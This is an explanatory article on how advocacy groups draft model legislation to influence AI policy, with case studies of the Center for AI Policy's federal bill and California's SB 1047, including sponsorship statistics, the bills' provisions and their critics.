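# Drafting model legislation as a way to influence AI policy

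## How outside drafts become bills, and what the first draft is worth

Model legislation is bill text that people outside a legislature write for lawmakers to introduce, adapt or borrow from. Companies, trade associations, charities, city governments and law professors produce it. The best-known American source is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings conservative state legislators together with businesses and circulates model state laws. Since 2024, these have included one on artificial intelligence. Groups that worry about AI now draft bills too. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wrote a model bill for Congress, and advocacy groups helped write SB 1047, a California bill on the most capable AI models.

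People who want AI regulated are often told to bring lawmakers a finished bill, because whoever writes the first text shapes what follows. There is much better support for the claim that a busy office takes up an idea more readily when somebody has already drafted it than for the claim that the drafter's preferences survive into the law.

### From an outside group to a vote

Only a member of Congress may introduce a bill, though anyone may write one. An outside group has to find a willing member, and in practice it deals with that member's staff, often a legislative assistant who also covers several other subjects. Sitaraman (2015), a law professor who had worked as senior counsel to Senator Elizabeth Warren, describes members in *The Origins of Legislation* as decisionmakers who almost never write or edit bill text. If he is right, the main alternative to an outside draft is whatever an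 assistant could write in the time available.

An office that likes the idea will usually send the text to legislative counsel, the legislature's own lawyers. The House and the Senate each have a nonpartisan counsel's office, organised by subject. Its lawyers fix cross-references, match the terms to existing statutes and put the text into proper form. They will also write a whole bill from a statement of policy goals, so a group with only a clear memo can still get a bill drafted. Staff may skip legislative counsel, though few think that wise. Many staff also consult the agency that would enforce the law, whose officials can explain how a clause would work in practice and how many people it would take to run.

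The member then introduces the bill, and it goes to one or more committees. Most bills die there. If the committee's chair takes an interest, members and staff rewrite the text, and the members vote on amendments and send the result to the full chamber. Both chambers must pass identical text before it reaches the president. The outside group can suggest wording, object to amendments and withdraw its support, but it has no vote.

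A bill follows much the same route in California, but "sponsor" has a different meaning there. In Congress, the sponsor is the legislator who introduces the bill. In California, that legislator is called the author and controls the bill's amendments, while the sponsor is an outside group that proposes the bill, often helps to write it, and campaigns for it. KQED's *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself* (2015) describes AB 720, a bill to loosen the limits on how many carbon allowances one company could hold. Its author, Assemblyman Ken Cooley, openly said that he had not written it and was no energy expert. The sponsor, a manufacturers' association, had asked technical and legal experts to draft the language.

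California has no rule requiring anyone to disclose an outside group's role in a bill. Committee staff name a bill's outside sponsor in their written analysis, but they rely on a form that legislators fill in voluntarily. In December 2014 Senator Jerry Hill met airline lobbyists about how counties tax aircraft, and two people at the meeting told KQED that the airlines had already drafted bill language. The bill that followed listed no sponsor. Hill uses the word only when an interest group controls a bill's amendments, and he said he made the decisions on his bills.

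Members of Congress are also reluctant to admit borrowing text, so the practice is hard to measure. The best estimate comes from a survey of congressional staff by the law professors Lisa Bressman and Abbe Gluck, which Sitaraman cites. Staff attributed 34% of first drafts to outside groups and policy experts, and another 25% to the White House and federal agencies. These figures are staff members' impressions, and they cover first drafts of all kinds, most of which never become law.

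### The practical case for bringing text

In May and June 2023 Akash Wasil, an AI safety advocate, held between 50 and 70 meetings with congressional staff about the risks of AI. Many staffers asked whether he had draft legislation, and he concluded that they want to see a short version of a regulatory idea, written like a bill. He thought the meetings had mostly got staff to think more about the subject and to move it up their offices' lists of AI priorities. The requests for a draft show that offices want something concrete, but not that anyone would have introduced the text. Asking for a draft may also be a quick way to find out whether a visitor is serious.

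Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, gives two further reasons for drafting a bill. Ready text saves scarce staff time, because staff who have to sift through policy options and work out a bill's mechanics have less time to win over colleagues. Drafting also forces the advocate to decide who does what. A paper can recommend "oversight" of AI developers, but a bill has to name the department responsible, and staff kept asking his group which department that would be. Green-Lowe accepts that a white paper can be nearly as useful if it includes a budget, a staff estimate and a place in government for the new office, since legislative counsel can turn it into a bill. His account suggests that much of a draft's value comes from the decisions it contains, and less from its statutory form.

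Timing also matters, because a group that starts writing after a crisis may find that a congressional office has already picked up somebody else's bill. Members of Congress sometimes introduce a bill with no hope of passing it, so that a text is ready when circumstances change. Sitaraman also notes that when speed matters, offices lean towards ways of drafting that take less work, and taking text from a private author is less work than running a committee process.

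### What theory implies about influence

Political scientists call this kind of help a legislative subsidy. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff 2006) tries to explain why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them, which looks wasteful if lobbying is a way of buying votes or changing minds. In the paper's model, a legislator cares about several issues but has a fixed amount of staff time. A lobbyist who supplies research, political intelligence or bill text on one of those issues reduces the staff time needed to make progress on it, so the legislator does more on that issue without changing goals. Opponents would have no use for this help, so lobbyists offer it to allies.

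If this is right, the legislators with the fewest resources should rely most on outside text. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) found this pattern among state legislators in 1995. Junior members outside the policy leadership, who had less help of their own, put forward ALEC's bills much more often than other members. Conservatives and Republicans also put them forward much more often, as one would expect of allies.

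A subsidy of this kind changes how much work a legislator does on an issue, but it doesn't necessarily let the drafter move the bill's content away from what the legislator wanted. Alexander Hirsch and Kenneth Shotts address this question in their work on policy development, including *Policy-Development Monopolies* (2018). They separate a policy's position, on which people disagree, from its quality, which everyone values. Quality includes whether the policy works, what it costs, and whether it will stand up in court. Someone who works to improve the quality of a policy can tie that quality to a position the decisionmaker would otherwise reject, so the decisionmaker may accept both.

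The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from any real bill. Put policy on a line, with the legislator's ideal at 0 and the drafter's at 1. The legislator values a bill at its quality minus the squared distance from 0, and having no bill is worth 0. Suppose the drafter offers a bill of quality *q* at position *y*. The legislator accepts if

*q* − *y*² ≥ 0,

so the furthest the drafter can pull the policy is *y* = √*q*. With a quality of 0.25, that is 0.5, halfway to the drafter's ideal. The legislator ends up no better off than with no bill at all, because the drafter has spent the whole value of the good work on moving the position. Getting all the way to 1 would take a quality of 1, four times as much for twice the distance.

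All of this depends on the legislator having to take the text whole. If the legislator can amend the bill back to 0 without losing any of its quality, the legislator does so and gets the full 0.25, and the drafter has not moved the policy. The drafter may still prefer a well-made law at 0 to no law, which would be reason enough to write one, but the draft is then again a subsidy to the legislator and gives the drafter no control over the content.

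Real bills fall somewhere between the two cases. If an AI bill covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, a legislator can easily change that amount and leave the rest of the text intact. A clause that an agency has agreed to administer, or that holds a coalition together, is harder to alter without losing what made it valuable. Provisions may also survive because nobody looked at them closely. Sitaraman warns that a member may not fully understand an expertly drafted bill, and surveys of staff suggest that many members vote from summaries. Inattention is a less respectable source of influence than quality, and a less dependable one when well-paid opponents contest the bill.

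### Sponsored bills in California

California offers the best statistics because its committee analyses name sponsors. In *Groups as Lawmakers*, Kroeger (2022) collected those analyses for 1993 to 2014. Of the bills that legislators introduced, 40% had outside sponsors, as did more than 60% of the bills that became law, so sponsored bills passed at more than twice the rate of the others. Legislators also carried fewer group-sponsored bills as they gained experience, which again fits the idea of a subsidy.

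Sponsored bills might be easier to pass for other reasons, so Kroeger used matching to compare each one with unsponsored bills that were similar in length and number of cosponsors, in whether they were urgency or local measures, and in whether the author belonged to the majority party. Sponsored bills still passed about 39 percentage points more often. That average includes many bills sponsored by state agencies and local governments. Among bills with at least one sponsor of another kind, the gap was about 21 points, which is the more relevant figure for an advocacy group.

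The share of laws that had a sponsor is easy to confuse with the share of sponsored bills that became law, particularly as both have come out at around 60%. Kroeger's figure of more than 60% is the share of laws that had a sponsor. A 2010 San Jose Mercury News investigation found that 60% of the sponsored bills of 2007–08 became law. For 2013–14, KQED put the success rate of sponsored bills at 67%, against 43% for all bills. Yet only 15% of that session's bills listed a sponsor. These three figures imply that sponsored bills made up only about 23% of the session's new laws.

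That 15% is lower than earlier counts. The Mercury News found sponsors on 39% of bills in 2007–08, and Lake Tahoe News' *Interest groups often write legislation* gives 27% for 2011–12. One legislator's chief of staff told KQED that the Capitol had learned from the unflattering coverage of 2010 to stop identifying so many sponsors. Different counting methods may explain some of the fall, since KQED searched the analyses for variations on a phrase. But if legislators now name sponsors selectively, a success rate based on the named ones could be too high or too low.

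Kroeger trusts the records more. Legislators have named sponsors as unpopular as the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. In the late 1980s, undercover FBI agents put forward two bills in Sacramento on behalf of companies that did not exist, and the committee analyses listed those companies as sponsors. To test how much it would matter if groups hid their sponsorship of failed bills, she also relabelled random batches of failed, unsponsored Assembly bills from 2009 to 2014 as sponsored. When she relabelled 15% of them, the link between sponsorship and passage weakened but was still strong. It disappeared only when she relabelled half.

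The association between sponsorship and passage is probably real, but the sponsor's text may not have caused it. Groups have good reason to sponsor bills that can win, and they also choose capable authors and lobby for the bills. A former lobbyist who explained the high success rate to KQED talked about the coalition, the message and the right legislator to carry the bill, and did not mention drafting. Kroeger found that sponsorship still went with passage in 2011–12 after she controlled for whether any group had declared support or opposition, but that control does not measure how hard a sponsor worked. Some sponsors bring only an idea and leave the wording to others, and a sponsored bill can pass after amendments have removed most of what the group wrote.

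### Borrowed wording in AI bills

Comparing texts shows more directly what happens to a drafter's words. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a project of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, compared three model bills with 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions from January 2023 to mid-April 2025. The models came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, ALEC and, reportedly, Workday, a human resources software company. The researchers split each text into sentences, ignored any under ten words, and scored how closely the rest matched. They called a bill highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80% or more.

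| Model bill | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to mid-April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

That makes at most 25 matches, or about 1.4% of the sample. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers cut the longest bills down to the passages around their search terms, and the test misses ideas that legislators adopted in new words. Still, the results don't support the idea that a few templates lie behind most AI legislation.

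The closest match was the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a Senate bill that follows the Lawyers' Committee text almost sentence by sentence, though the office that took the text dropped its whole title on data security. Both the Lawyers' Committee and the ACLU endorsed the bill. Knowing who wrote a draft can also give legislators a reason to reject it, which may have happened with Workday's template. Journalists at The Record traced the template to several state bills in 2024, and Pham and colleagues think this coverage and advocacy groups' opposition may help explain why only one similar bill appeared in early 2025.

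Similar wording does not show who copied whom. The Lawyers' Committee released its model bill in December 2023, yet four bills from 2023 resemble it. Unless all four date from the last weeks of that year or were changed later, the model must have borrowed from the bills or shared an earlier source with them. The comparison also measures only how much text was reused in introduced bills, not whether those bills passed.

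### When anyone can produce a draft

All of this evidence comes from a time when writing a bill took a lawyer's skill or a good deal of patience. Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (August 2026) reported that congressional offices and outside groups now send the House Office of Legislative Counsel proposals written with chatbots, many of them full of errors. The article draws on interviews with eight current and former officials who have worked in or with the office. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* and other accounts repeat Owen Dahlkamp's reporting for Politico without confirming it independently. One of his anonymous sources, whom Gizmodo quotes, said that the lawyers spend more time repairing such drafts than they would need to write the bills themselves.

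The size of the burden is unclear. Gizmodo also cites Warren Burke, who heads the office, as saying that requests for legislation were 72% higher in 2025 than two years earlier. That figure covers all requests, whether a person or an AI wrote the text, and TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes the strain as part of a much longer decline in Congress's ability to make policy. But nobody disputes that staff use the tools. The Washington Post (2026) reported that an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna had pasted a chatbot's reply, including its time stamp, into the public summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill. Luna wrote that "most staff use it."

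For an outside group, her remark matters more than the errors, which better models and more careful users can reduce. If an assistant can get passable text in an afternoon, an outsider's draft saves less time than it did in 2023 and can't move policy as far. In the illustration above, the legislator's alternative to the outside draft was no bill, worth 0. Suppose the office can now produce its own bill at position 0 with a quality of 0.16. The outsider's draft, still of quality 0.25, has to beat that bill, so the furthest it can move policy falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

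A carefully formatted bill is also weaker evidence than it used to be that a group paid someone to think the policy through. Legislative counsel's review therefore matters more, but drafts can bypass it. Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative, told McQue in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that policy staff worry about lobbyists handing AI-written language straight to a committee, where it could pass without a lawyer reading it. She knew of no case in which that had happened.

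Producing bill text quickly doesn't make the harder parts of the job any easier. Somebody still has to ask an agency whether it would run the new office, settle on a definition that all the bill's supporters can defend, and find a legislator who will spend time on it. A group that has done those things can give legislative counsel two pages of notes and let them write the bill.

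## The Center for AI Policy's model bill for Congress

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) wrote and published a complete bill before any member of Congress had agreed to introduce it. Four volunteers with no political experience launched the group in June 2023. In their announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*, they said they aimed to build a "stop button for AI" in the US government and promised to turn policy ideas into legislative text.

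The Center for AI Policy had a bill by March 2024, when its web page *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) offered the text to congressional offices and linked it to part of a 284-page plan by the company Gladstone AI. The group publicly launched the bill on 9 April with a press release, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Green-Lowe, by then executive director, said that the group had already held about 80 meetings on Capitol Hill about the bill, but the bill had no congressional sponsor. Some web pages misattribute it. *The Dawn of Regulation*, for example, credits it to Senators Martin Heinrich, Todd Young and Gary Peters.

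### How the bill would have worked

Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* went through the text clause by clause soon after the launch. The bill would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by a presidential appointee confirmed by the Senate. The agency's senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a leading AI laboratory in the previous three years.

The bill sorted AI systems into four tiers. The lower two initially depended on how much computation the final training run used, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps.

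| Tier | Which systems | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Under 10²⁴ FLOP | Nothing |
| Medium concern | 10²⁴ FLOP or more, unless a higher tier applies | Register the training plan and test the system every month |
| High concern | Systems with a capability that could pose major security risks, or at or very near the frontier of AI development | Obtain permits |
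| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | Meet deployment rules that the agency would write within 30 months |

Under the bill, a medium-concern system that reached 80% on any of several listed benchmarks would have counted as high-concern, so the developer would have had to stop training and report it.

High-concern systems would have needed separate permits for hardware, training, deployment and possession of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Each permit was narrow, so a company would have had to apply again if it substantially expanded a computing cluster or gave a model features that its training permit did not list. Three "AI Judges", drawn at random from a pool, would score each application and decide within 60 days. A company that lost could appeal to a board and then to the courts. Makers of specialised tools such as fraud detectors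 could use a form of less than two pages.

Developers would also have faced strict liability, so victims would not have had to prove negligence, though the bill made an exception for honest error. Developers could not use their failure to foresee a model's misbehaviour as a defence. Anyone who trained a model after the agency had refused a permit risked 10 to 25 years in prison. The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, allowing the government to suspend permits, seize model weights or halt frontier AI work.

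### Finding a department for the new office

Staff kept asking where the new office would sit, so CAIP studied how the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security are organised. It also talked to employees of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and learned that NIST, which is not a regulator, had no interest in enforcing AI safety rules. CAIP concluded that Commerce would need a new regulatory office.

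Green-Lowe credits this choice to drafting, and a literature review would probably not have revealed NIST's reluctance. But Mowshowitz read the April 2024 text as creating a new agency outside the existing ones. Someone with political experience, who read the bill at his request, praised the drafting but thought the separate agency was a serious mistake. If they read the text correctly, CAIP wrote a whole bill before it settled the question, and the choice came more from showing people the draft than from writing it.

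### The critics

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the proposal an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint is when the government stops speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. The objection therefore depends on treating the training or release of a model as speech, and Duffield did not argue for that in his short statement. Mowshowitz replied that such critics cry wolf over every bill, which may be true but does not answer the constitutional objection.

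CAIP seems to have expected its bill to be challenged in court. Many statutes contain a severability clause, under which judges keep the rest of a law if they strike down one part. In its version, CAIP also asked judges to amend the offending part to reduce security risks as far as the Constitution allowed. Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, took this as a claim that AI was too frightening for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz liked the idea of letting courts amend a law, though he acknowledged that they do not normally have that power.

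Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, attacked the agency's power to make rules, and Mowshowitz agreed with him about one clause. When Congress rejects an agency's rule, the law bars the agency from reissuing one that is substantially the same. Under CAIP's bill, changing one important threshold or penalty by 20% would have made the rule different enough to reissue. Mowshowitz thought CAIP should remove the clause.

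Chilson went further in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, which blames the bill on effective altruism, a charitable movement whose donors fund much of the work on AI safety. He wrote that the agency would regulate even weather forecasting systems, that open-source projects would have to verify their users' identities, and that the administrator could shut down the frontier AI industry for six months on his own authority. Green-Lowe replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the bill exempted weather models and waived application fees for open-source projects, and that the emergency powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them.

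The reply was incomplete. According to Mowshowitz, weather models got the short form, which is not quite an exemption, and a fee waiver does not affect identity checks. Mowshowitz favours this general kind of regulation, but he too thought that open models would struggle under the bill. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor the model or shut it down, and he thought such a model would fail five of the eight tests for a deployment permit.

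He still called the bill serious and thoughtful, but he complained that the 10²⁴ threshold was too low, that officials could mark an applicant down for its reputation, and that the text left too many hard decisions to an agency that did not yet exist. A harsher reader of his review estimated that about 50 provisions had no precedent in federal law, and argued that each was another way for the statute to fail.

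In 2025 a critic on an online forum made almost the opposite complaint to Chilson's. The critic objected that CAIP had written computing thresholds into the statute, where they would go out of date, although legislators usually leave such details to an agency. Green-Lowe pointed to a clause that gave the administrator power to "update or modify any of the technical thresholds". The critic replied that the methods of regulation might go out of date too, and the clause does not cover those. The clause is part of the same rulemaking power that alarmed Chilson, so CAIP could hardly have satisfied both critics.

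### The 2025 rewrite

CAIP published a new version, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2025, when Republicans controlled Congress and the White House. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), the bill exempted any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training, a much narrower scope than before. Independent auditors would check whether a developer had adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audits and could demand more safeguards before it issued a deployment permit.

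Green-Lowe called this scheme more Republican-friendly because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. The government kept its veto over deployment, so the main change was who checked first. The liability rules also looked milder, because private groups could sue only if they suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage.

CAIP admitted on its web page for the bill, *Model Legislation* (2025), that the text was "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress. It invited congressional offices to use part of the bill or negotiate a compromise, and said it was flexible about whether anyone attached its name to the result. It had also drafted three "bite-sized" policies for offices that wanted something smaller.

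### What CAIP achieved

In May 2025 Green-Lowe published an account of the group's first two years as part of a fundraising appeal. He counted 406 congressional meetings. CAIP had publicly endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices had quoted it in their press releases. Three offices had also accepted its edits to their own bills. He described the edits as the kind that would give a safety office more power or protect its officials' financial independence.

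Green-Lowe did not name those three offices because he thought doing so would seriously breach Washington's norms, so outsiders cannot check what CAIP changed or how much it mattered. None of the three bills passed. He blamed an unusually unproductive Congress, though a commenter objected that many bills had passed as parts of larger packages. He did not report that anyone had introduced CAIP's own bill or that Congress had enacted any of it. The number of meetings shows that staff were willing to listen to the group, and he argued that repeated meetings with senior staff reflected more than politeness.

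The most concrete of these results came from changing other people's text, which weakens the case for arriving with a finished bill. An office with its own draft already has a member who wants to introduce it, and an aide can accept a good edit in minutes. The Future of Life Institute (2024), another group that campaigns on AI risk, also worked from existing texts, publishing a clause-by-clause comparison of two pending AI bills, one from each chamber. However, a commenter has to work within the basic scheme someone else chose. CAIP might persuade an office to strengthen a safety institute, but it could not expect an edit to turn a bill about voluntary standards into a permit system.

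Publishing a whole bill lets a group propose its own scheme and lets anyone check whether its parts work together. It also gives opponents dozens of clauses to attack before anyone in Congress supports the bill. But a group can publish a bill and also comment on other bills, and the model bill may have helped CAIP get some of its chances to comment. Green-Lowe says that talking about mandatory audits led to invitations to come back and to edit offices' bills, whereas talking about banning superintelligence research was met with "blank stares".

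### Why the money ran out

When Green-Lowe made his appeal, CAIP had about $150,000 left and needed at least $133,000 a month. In 2024 several donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. In 2025 the group approached Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and six other funders without success, and it soon began to close. Its newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, reported that the staff had spent part of their last normal week finishing an estimate of what the model bill would cost to implement.

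People who followed the group disagree about why this happened. Green-Lowe blames funders who, in his view, prefer research to advocacy and judge applications without written criteria. A former colleague partly agrees but gives more weight to CAIP's own mistakes, especially hiring too quickly and putting people in the wrong jobs. Thomas Larsen, the co-founder who had first led the group, left in the spring of 2024, partly because political change had proved harder than he expected. Some outsiders suspect that his departure made donors who knew him lose trust in CAIP. Commenters on Green-Lowe's appeal suggested that hostile press coverage of AI safety donors had scared off funders, or that some funders were too close to AI companies.

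These explanations could all be partly true, and the funders gave Green-Lowe no specific criticism that would help him choose between them. A major donor did tell him it tried to estimate how much good a group's proposed laws would do and how close they had come to passing. An ambitious bill like the Center's does badly on the second measure however well it is drafted. Green-Lowe thought the size of the possible benefit should have made up for that.

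### Later bills that resemble it

At first, CAIP hoped Congress would pass a law soon. In its founding announcement, the group spoke of using the energy of the moment to pass meaningful legislation, and in 2024 Green-Lowe urged Congress to pass the model bill swiftly. By May 2025, Green-Lowe described a more patient goal of having a trusted plan ready whenever Congress decided to act. By that standard, later bills are a fairer test of the group's influence than the record up to 2025.

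The earliest candidate is the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Senator Mitt Romney and several colleagues introduced in December 2024 and which expired when that Congress ended. Green-Lowe points out that it would have put a new office in the Commerce Department, where CAIP had also concluded such an office should go. But Romney and three other senators had published their own two-page framework in April 2024, the month of CAIP's launch. Green-Lowe also notes that Romney's bill, unlike CAIP's, dealt only with the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction and had no provision for AI systems that escape human control. Anyone who wanted a regulator near NIST, but knew that NIST would not regulate, could have chosen Commerce independently.

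The Great American AI Act has more in common with CAIP's 2025 text. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June 2026 as a 269-page discussion draft, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it would require large developers to hire private auditors licensed and overseen by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAIP had proposed private audits under federal supervision a year earlier. But the draft has no equivalent of CAIP's deployment permit. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, stresses that the audits come after training and that no federal agency gets a veto.

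Other people's work explains the draft at least as well. The draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), another bill text written outside Congress, had already combined transparency rules for frontier developers with a three-year pause on state regulation. The Institute for Law & AI traces the draft to months of negotiation between Obernolte and Trahan. Trahan wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, moved her to support it.

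Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three more proposals in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, which brings them closer to CAIP's scheme than the June draft was. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, much like a deployment permit. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. A text of *The FRONTIER Act* on her House website lists Obernolte as the member introducing it, so it probably grew out of the pair's negotiations.

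Nobody appears to have documented an office taking language from CAIP for any of these bills. CAIP had told offices that they need not credit it, so the lack of credit proves little. The bills' similarities to CAIP's proposals also prove little, because the shared ideas were available from many sources. Other industries have long had permits, audits and liability rules, and CAIP had linked its own first bill to Gladstone AI's plan, which congressional staff could read.

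Better evidence would be a staff member's memory of using the text, or a sentence-by-sentence comparison like the one Pham and colleagues ran on other model bills. The provisions to look for are CAIP's unusual ones, such as the randomly chosen panels of AI Judges or the 20% rule, which two drafters are unlikely to have invented separately.

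## California's SB 1047 and the groups that helped write it

Scott Wiener, a Democratic California state senator from San Francisco, wanted a bill on advanced AI and looked for groups to help him write it, whereas the Center for AI Policy wrote its bill before looking for a legislator. Wiener got SB 1047 through both houses in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker Wiener bill that two of SB 1047's three sponsors also sponsored.

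### From an intent bill to a veto

Senator Scott Wiener began in September 2023 with SB 294, an intent bill, which states an aim and invites comment before anyone writes the full text. His office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, already outlined most of a regulatory scheme. Developers of the most advanced models would submit plans for testing them and responding to signs of danger. A body would review the plans, and developers who failed to take precautions would be liable. Cloud companies would have to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train such models. The state would also build CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies. Wiener said he had already consulted experts in industry and academia, including the Alignment Research Center, a group founded by the AI safety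 researcher Paul Christiano.

Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2024 that Wiener next sought organisations to turn the intent bill into detailed legislation. He found three: the Action Fund, which is the advocacy arm of the research organisation CAIS; Encode Justice (now Encode), a youth group that campaigns on AI; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wants the public to share in AI's benefits. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, from Wiener's office, listed all three as sponsors when he introduced SB 1047 in February 2024.

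The version that the California Legislature passed, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $100 million, and models made by spending more than $10 million on further training of a covered one. According to 80,000 Hours, no model met these thresholds at the time. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also required them to publish a safety plan, be able to shut down the copies they controlled, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

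This was much less than the Center for AI Policy wanted from Congress. Calvin called the bill modest and pointed out that it had no licensing, strict liability or government testing. Its opponents included Google, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Representative Nancy Pelosi. The Assembly still passed it 49–15 and the Senate 29–9, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. Senator Scott Wiener replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, that he would have welcomed this input while there was still time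 to change the text.

### Who wrote the text

Calvin, who took part in the work, said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod* that the sponsors gave technical advice, while Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions. He told 80,000 Hours that the groups had put "technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's intentions. He added that some legislators defer heavily to staff and outside groups, but that Wiener was closely involved in the details.

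Pirate Wires, a technology publication critical of the bill, claimed in July 2024 that the Action Fund had written it "in all but name". Its evidence was that Wiener had approached the group, and that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had explained the bill in detail online and testified for it. This shows that the group was closely involved, but a campaigner can know a bill in detail without having written it. The article mainly accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest, and it also printed Calvin's statement about who made the decisions. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* went further and named Hendrycks himself as a drafter.

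In reply to similar claims, an anonymous commenter on the newsletter Hyperdimensional said that Hendrycks had no part in drafting the intent bill and was not heavily involved in the sponsors' work, but gave no evidence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that Wiener wrote the bill and then revised it after consulting almost every faction of the AI community. After the veto, Wiener credited "some of the leading AI minds on the planet".

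Calvin and Pirate Wires may disagree less than they seem to. The groups could have written most of the technical clauses while Wiener's office decided which ones to keep, which would be ordinary sponsorship in California. Settling this would require the drafts that passed between the sponsors, Wiener's staff and legislative counsel, which do not appear to be public.

It is also unclear what each sponsor contributed. Calvin described the three groups as adding technical detail together. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said the bill had youth input but did not point to a clause. Encode's campaigning is easier to see. Dean Ball, a critic of the bill quoted in Astral Codex Ten, wrote that the group had recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to the cause. This may have helped the bill, but it doesn't show who chose the wording.

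Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, credits Economic Security California Action with the idea of the CalCompute cluster and suggests that somebody made a deal to combine it with the safety rules. The group did champion CalCompute, and its director, Teri Olle, devoted most of her statement at the bill's introduction to it. But CalCompute was already in SB 294, and Wiener's office said at the time that it built on a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud. If Wiener approached the sponsors only after publishing SB 294, as Calvin says, either Economic Security California Action had advised him earlier or the group took up an idea he already had.

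### Four provisions from first draft to law

Digital Policy Alert records that the text introduced on 7 February 2024 already contained CalCompute and a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The table starts with the version of 20 March, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes in detail. It ends with the law Newsom signed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

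| Provision | SB 1047, March 2024 | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division | A new division in the Department of Technology | No division; a nine-member board approves rules that an existing agency writes | No board; the Department of Technology advises the legislature |
| Penalties before harm | Up to 10% of development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation | None for unsafe development unless there is harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm needed |
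| Written safety plan | Goes to the division; not needed if the developer can rule out hazardous capabilities | Every covered developer publishes one, with redactions | Only developers with revenue above $500 million publish one |
| CalCompute | Consultants plan it for the Department of Technology | A consortium plans it, if the legislature provides money | Much the same, with a preference for the University of California |

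In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asked for amendments that put the division under a five-member board (*SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024). In August Wiener removed the division from the bill, enlarged the board and gave the division's main duties to the Government Operations Agency. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin attributed the change to stakeholders who worried about excessive overhead. One of them was Anthropic, which doubted that California could find the money and technical staff for a new regulator. Calvin thought the company had a fair point, but he also mentioned the state's budget deficit, which gave Wiener a separate reason to cut costs as the bill went through the appropriations committee.

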